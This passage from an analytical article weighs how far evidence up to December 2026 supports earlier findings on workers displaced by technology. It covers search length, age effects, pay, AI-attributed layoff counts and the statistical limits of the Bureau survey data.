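| Mei and Rindels on past technologies, April 2026 | Evidence on AI-exposed jobs by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Search about one month longer | About one month longer | Borne out |
| Younger workers cope better | Three weeks' delay under 35, five weeks from 35 | Borne out so far, for those who had a job |
| Move into more routine work | New jobs also AI-exposed | Not a test of the same thing |
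| New job pays over 3% less in real terms | Pay figures for displaced workers in general | Not tested |
| Higher risk of losing the next job too | Follow-up of about a year at most for those displaced in 2025 | Too early |
| Smaller losses for graduates and city dwellers | Too early, according to Goldman | Not tested |
| Retraining raises later pay | None of the survey questions the Bureau describes is about courses | Not tested |
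| Larger losses in a recession | No recession | Not tested |
| Ten-year earnings growth lower by 5 to 10 points | None | Unknown until about 2035 |
| Later home-buying, less wealth, fewer marriages | None | Unknown for years |

By December, two of the ten findings had clear support, and both concern the first months after a job loss. The more alarming findings, about pay and wealth over a decade, had none. The headline on Lichtenberg's October article, that AI layoffs were starting to leave a "long-lasting" scar, therefore overstated the evidence. Mei had used the phrase for the damage from earlier technologies, and it was too early to tell whether people who lost jobs in 2025 would suffer lasting damage.

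The close match on search time is also a little odd, because Mei was measuring different things. In April he and Rindels studied people from occupations that technology was shrinking, but an AI-exposed occupation need not be shrinking, and employment in the most exposed group in the ADP payroll data had grown slightly. A typist in 1990 searched longer for work because typing jobs were disappearing. If an accountant in 2025 also searched a month longer, but the number of accountants did not fall, the reason may have been different. For example, employers may have kept their staff but stopped hiring.

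Whether AI causes downgrading also remains open. In April, "routine" described work that needed few analytical and interpersonal skills. AI-exposed jobs are not all routine in that sense, since language models can do much of a financial analyst's work as well as a file clerk's. If one displaced analyst becomes an analyst elsewhere and another becomes a data-entry clerk, both have moved to AI-exposed jobs, but only the second has moved to more routine work, as the typesetters did. Occupation codes for the old and new jobs would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

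Young workers' better results apply only to those who already had a job, and much of AI's effect on the young seems to be that employers hire fewer of them. In December, later Goldman research by Dong found that the unemployment rate of early-career tech workers had risen above the average for their industry (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). This is consistent with Mei's finding, because young people could return to work quickly after a layoff and still have a high unemployment rate if many of them were looking for a first job.

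Goldman also found that students were increasingly choosing degree subjects that lead to less exposed, faster-growing jobs. Most will not graduate for some years, so their choices can't have affected the results in the table, but those choices could make the next group of graduates less vulnerable than those who trained as programmers in 2022.

### Whether AI made the search longer

The workers in Mei's group lost AI-exposed jobs, but not necessarily because of AI. Employers attributed 71,825 announced cuts to AI from 2023 to 2025, equal to about 1% of the 7.4 million displaced workers. That count misses many cases, but even if the true number were ten times as high, about nine in ten displaced workers would have lost their jobs for other reasons. Many of those people must have worked in exposed occupations, which are common. Goldman's newer total, which Wilkins also reported, is 208,000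 AI-attributed layoffs since May 2023. It extends ten months past the end of the survey period and is still less than 3% of the 7.4 million.

AI could have lengthened the job search even for people it had not displaced. For example, if an insurer goes bankrupt and its claims clerks look for work at other insurers that have just automated claims, they will find fewer vacancies because of AI, even though AI did not cause their job losses. Mei's comparison would include this effect, as it should if the purpose is to learn how losing an exposed job affects workers.

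A weak hiring market could produce the same pattern without AI. An average search lasts five months if a worker has a 20% chance of finding a job each month, and six months if the chance is just under 17%. So a modest drop in white-collar hiring, whether from high interest rates or from overhiring in 2021 and 2022, would be enough to add the month Mei found. But other displaced workers were searching in the same economy, so hiring would have to have been weaker in exposed occupations than elsewhere, which is plausible for office work. Lichtenberg reported in November that Goldman expected the low-hire, low-fire market to last another year, so the two explanations may be hard to separate for some time.

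The older records allow a partial check because they begin with job losses in 2016, before ChatGPT. If people who lost jobs in the same exposed occupations in 2018 took three weeks longer to find work than other displaced workers, then only about one week of the extra month in 2025 is new. The other three weeks reflect something permanent about these occupations, such as slower recruitment for specialised posts. If the extra month Mei reports is already the increase over earlier years, his case for AI is much stronger. Even then, a slump in office hiring that began in 2022 would look like an effect of AI, since the two started at almost the same time.

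Wilkins gave a different reason for doubting that automation was behind the layoffs. He cited the analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work end up working 90 minutes longer a day, and concluded that AI was adding work instead of removing it. But longer days for people who use AI don't rule out job losses. If a marketing department cuts three of its ten staff and gives the other seven AI tools, those seven may work longer days even though three jobs are gone. People who already work long hours may also be the most likely to start using AI.

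Some of the results could also be due to chance, especially the more detailed ones. Fifteen thousand workers over ten years is about 1,500 for each year of job losses. If a third of those displaced in 2025 came from exposed jobs, the AI group would have about 500 members, and the 10-point gap in unemployment would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The two-week difference between age groups is less certain. With 250 exposed and 500 other workers in each age group, and search times that typically vary by 15 weeks, its standard error would be about 1.6 weeks, so the true difference could easily be zero. If only people who lost their jobs early in 2025 can count towards the one-year result, even the 10-point gap is based on only a few dozen workers from exposed jobs.

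The Bureau's estimates for small groups can swing widely. It publishes no percentages for groups of fewer than 75,000 people, which in 2024 excluded workers displaced from telecommunications and from computer manufacturing. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, the reemployment rate rose from 47.1% in January 2024 to 76.8% in January 2026. Taken at face value, this would mean that displaced workers in one of the industries most exposed to AI had become far more likely to find jobs, just as the ADP data showed employers hiring fewer young people for exposed work. The Bureau counts the rise as statistically significant, but it tests at the 90% level, where about one comparison in ten will appear significant even when nothing has changed, and it makes dozens of comparisons in each release.

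### When the open questions could have answers

If the Bureau keeps to its schedule, it will run the next survey in January 2028 and cover jobs lost from 2025 to 2027. People who lost their jobs in 2025 will have had at least two years to find new ones. The survey should also include many more displaced workers from occupations in which employers openly cited AI, since AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were already about twice the total for the three previous years. There should then be enough data to show whether the extra month has grown, and whether workers from exposed jobs took larger pay cuts than others.

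The survey can never measure ten-year earnings because it covers only the previous three years and doesn't follow anyone afterwards. The surveys that Mei and Rindels used in April follow people for decades, but even the youngest members of their two groups were over 40 in 2026, so those groups cannot be used to learn what happens to people who lose an AI-exposed job in their twenties.
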